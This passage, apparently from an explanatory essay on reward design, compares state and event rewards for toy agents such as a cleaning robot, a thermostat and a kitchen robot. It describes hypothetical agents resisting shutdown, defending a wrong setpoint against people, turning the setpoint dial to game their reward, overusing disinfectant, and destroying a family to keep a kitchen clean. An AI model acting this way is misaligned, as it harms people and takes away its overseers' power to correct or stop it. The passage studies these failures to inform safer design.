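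An effort penalty helps only when little is at stake. Suppose the cleaning robot faces a 1-in-1,000 risk of something that would leave the room dirty forever. With γ = 0.99, the honest cleaner can expect about 89 points in total, so removing the risk is worth 0.09 points, less than the effort of a single cleaning. With γ = 0.9999, it can expect about 8,900 points, so removing the same risk is worth the effort of 44 cleanings. Under average reward, it would accept any one-off effort to remove the risk, as with closing the window. Raising the penalty to match would stop the robot from doing ordinary cleaning. The penalty also covers only what the designer thought to include, which in Mickey's case left out the state of the floor.

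Being switched off is one such risk. In the film, Mickey tries to stop the broom and fails, and Soares argues that this is realistic for any system that can predict that shutdown would lower its score. A cleaning robot with a state reward would lose about 0.89 points per step while switched off. Event reward has the same problem, since a robot that is switched off can't earn points for repairs.

Soares wants systems that in some sense do "not try too hard". One approach is to set a reward level that counts as good enough and have the agent choose at random among the options that reach it. Leike and colleagues attribute this method to the same 2017 paper by Everitt and others. In the example room, the level might be 0.85 points per step. Ordinary cleaning reaches it, so the agent no longer has to prefer a locked door, but it might still pick the locked door by chance because that reaches the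 level too. Everitt and others show that the method greatly reduces the loss when the reward is wrong in only a small fraction of states. It therefore suits the tomato garden, where one square is wrong, better than it suits a reward that leaves out people altogether.

### Defending the wrong target

Rewarding a maintained state makes an agent hold its setpoint even if the setpoint is wrong. Suppose people want a room at 20 degrees but the designer has set the target at 23, and the agent loses one point per step for each degree of deviation. When someone opens a window and the room cools to 20, the agent loses 3 points per step, so it heats the room and shuts the window, just as it would if a storm had blown the window open. If the penalty is the square of the deviation, the agent loses 9 points per step, and it resists people most when the target is most wrong. The setpoint may also shift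 without anyone choosing a new one, as when a bonus for tasty food made Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals settle at a higher level.

An agent with an event reward also heats the room back to 23 degrees. But it earns a point each time it reheats the room after someone cools it, so it leaves the window open. Its target is just as wrong, though people can still interrupt it.

The obvious remedy is a dial that lets people change the setpoint, but if the agent's reward depends on the dial, the agent can reduce the deviation by turning the dial to match the room. An agent rewarded for each return to the target could earn a point every time it turned the dial away and back.

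Soares discusses a similar problem with a button that switches a system from its normal goal to shutting down. He wants people to be able to press the button, the system to have no incentive to control whether they do, and the system to avoid disabling the button by accident. As of 2017, he knew of no method that achieved all three. For example, a designer could adjust the scores so that the system's expected score is the same whether or not anyone presses the button. The system would then have no incentive to influence whether the button is pressed, but it would also have no incentive to keep the button working, and would accept an update that removed it.

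Even a correct setpoint covers only what the designer chose to measure. Soares quotes Stuart Russell's warning that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often set the others to extreme values. Suppose the cleaning robot can use up to ten units of disinfectant, and each unit lowers the chance of dirt by 0.001 per step. Using all ten raises its average reward from 0.89 to 0.90 points per step. The reward doesn't account for fumes, so the robot uses all ten every time.

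Event reward doesn't account for the fumes either. It happens to discourage disinfectant here, because the robot needs dirt to earn reward, but it would encourage any unpleasant chemical that made cleaning faster.

### A reward for a clean kitchen

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton are much more optimistic about rewarding cleanliness. They argue that a kitchen robot must develop perception, knowledge, memory and motor control to maximise cleanliness. It would also need language, to predict messes from conversation, and social intelligence, to encourage young children to make less mess.

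Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that the robot could instead destroy every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. The kitchen would then stay clean forever, with less work. This is the same strategy as the locked door, in a version that a far more capable robot could carry out.

The reply refutes only part of the original claim. A robot that got rid of the family would still need perception, motor control and probably a good deal of knowledge, but not the social intelligence to persuade a child to be tidier. More importantly for a designer, a reward that produces impressive abilities may still produce a terrible kitchen robot.

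Glukhov accepts that adding constraints to the reward or the kitchen is a possible solution, but says an intelligent person must choose them and check them again whenever the household gets a parakeet or a toddler. The robot can't learn the constraints by trial and error, because nobody can let it learn from experience that it shouldn't kill. Constraints that are too tight determine most of what the robot does, so the reward hardly matters, while constraints that are too loose may allow destructive behaviour.

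He also argues that cleanliness consists of several quantities, including clean floors, a clean oven, spotless wine glasses and the absence of smells. A robot with limited time has to neglect some of these to deal with others, and its task doesn't specify how much a spotless glass is worth compared with a clean oven. A setpoint for each quantity would help, because the robot would gain nothing by polishing a glass that is already within its tolerance band, but the designer would still have to decide how to weight the quantities.

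A more flexible reply is to make the agent uncertain about its reward. In a method Leike and colleagues describe, the agent treats its reward as evidence of what the designer wanted and becomes cautious where that evidence is ambiguous. A kitchen robot might reason that its designer never had a kitchen without a family in mind, and so leave the family alone. The method has shown promise on toy problems, but the agent has to be cautious about the right things, because a robot that was equally unsure about wiping the table would never clean anything.

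Event reward also needs constraints and weights. A robot that earned a point for every mess it cleaned would have a reason to keep the children and the parakeet, since they make messes, but no reason to spare the wine glasses, since each one it broke would give it another mess to clean.
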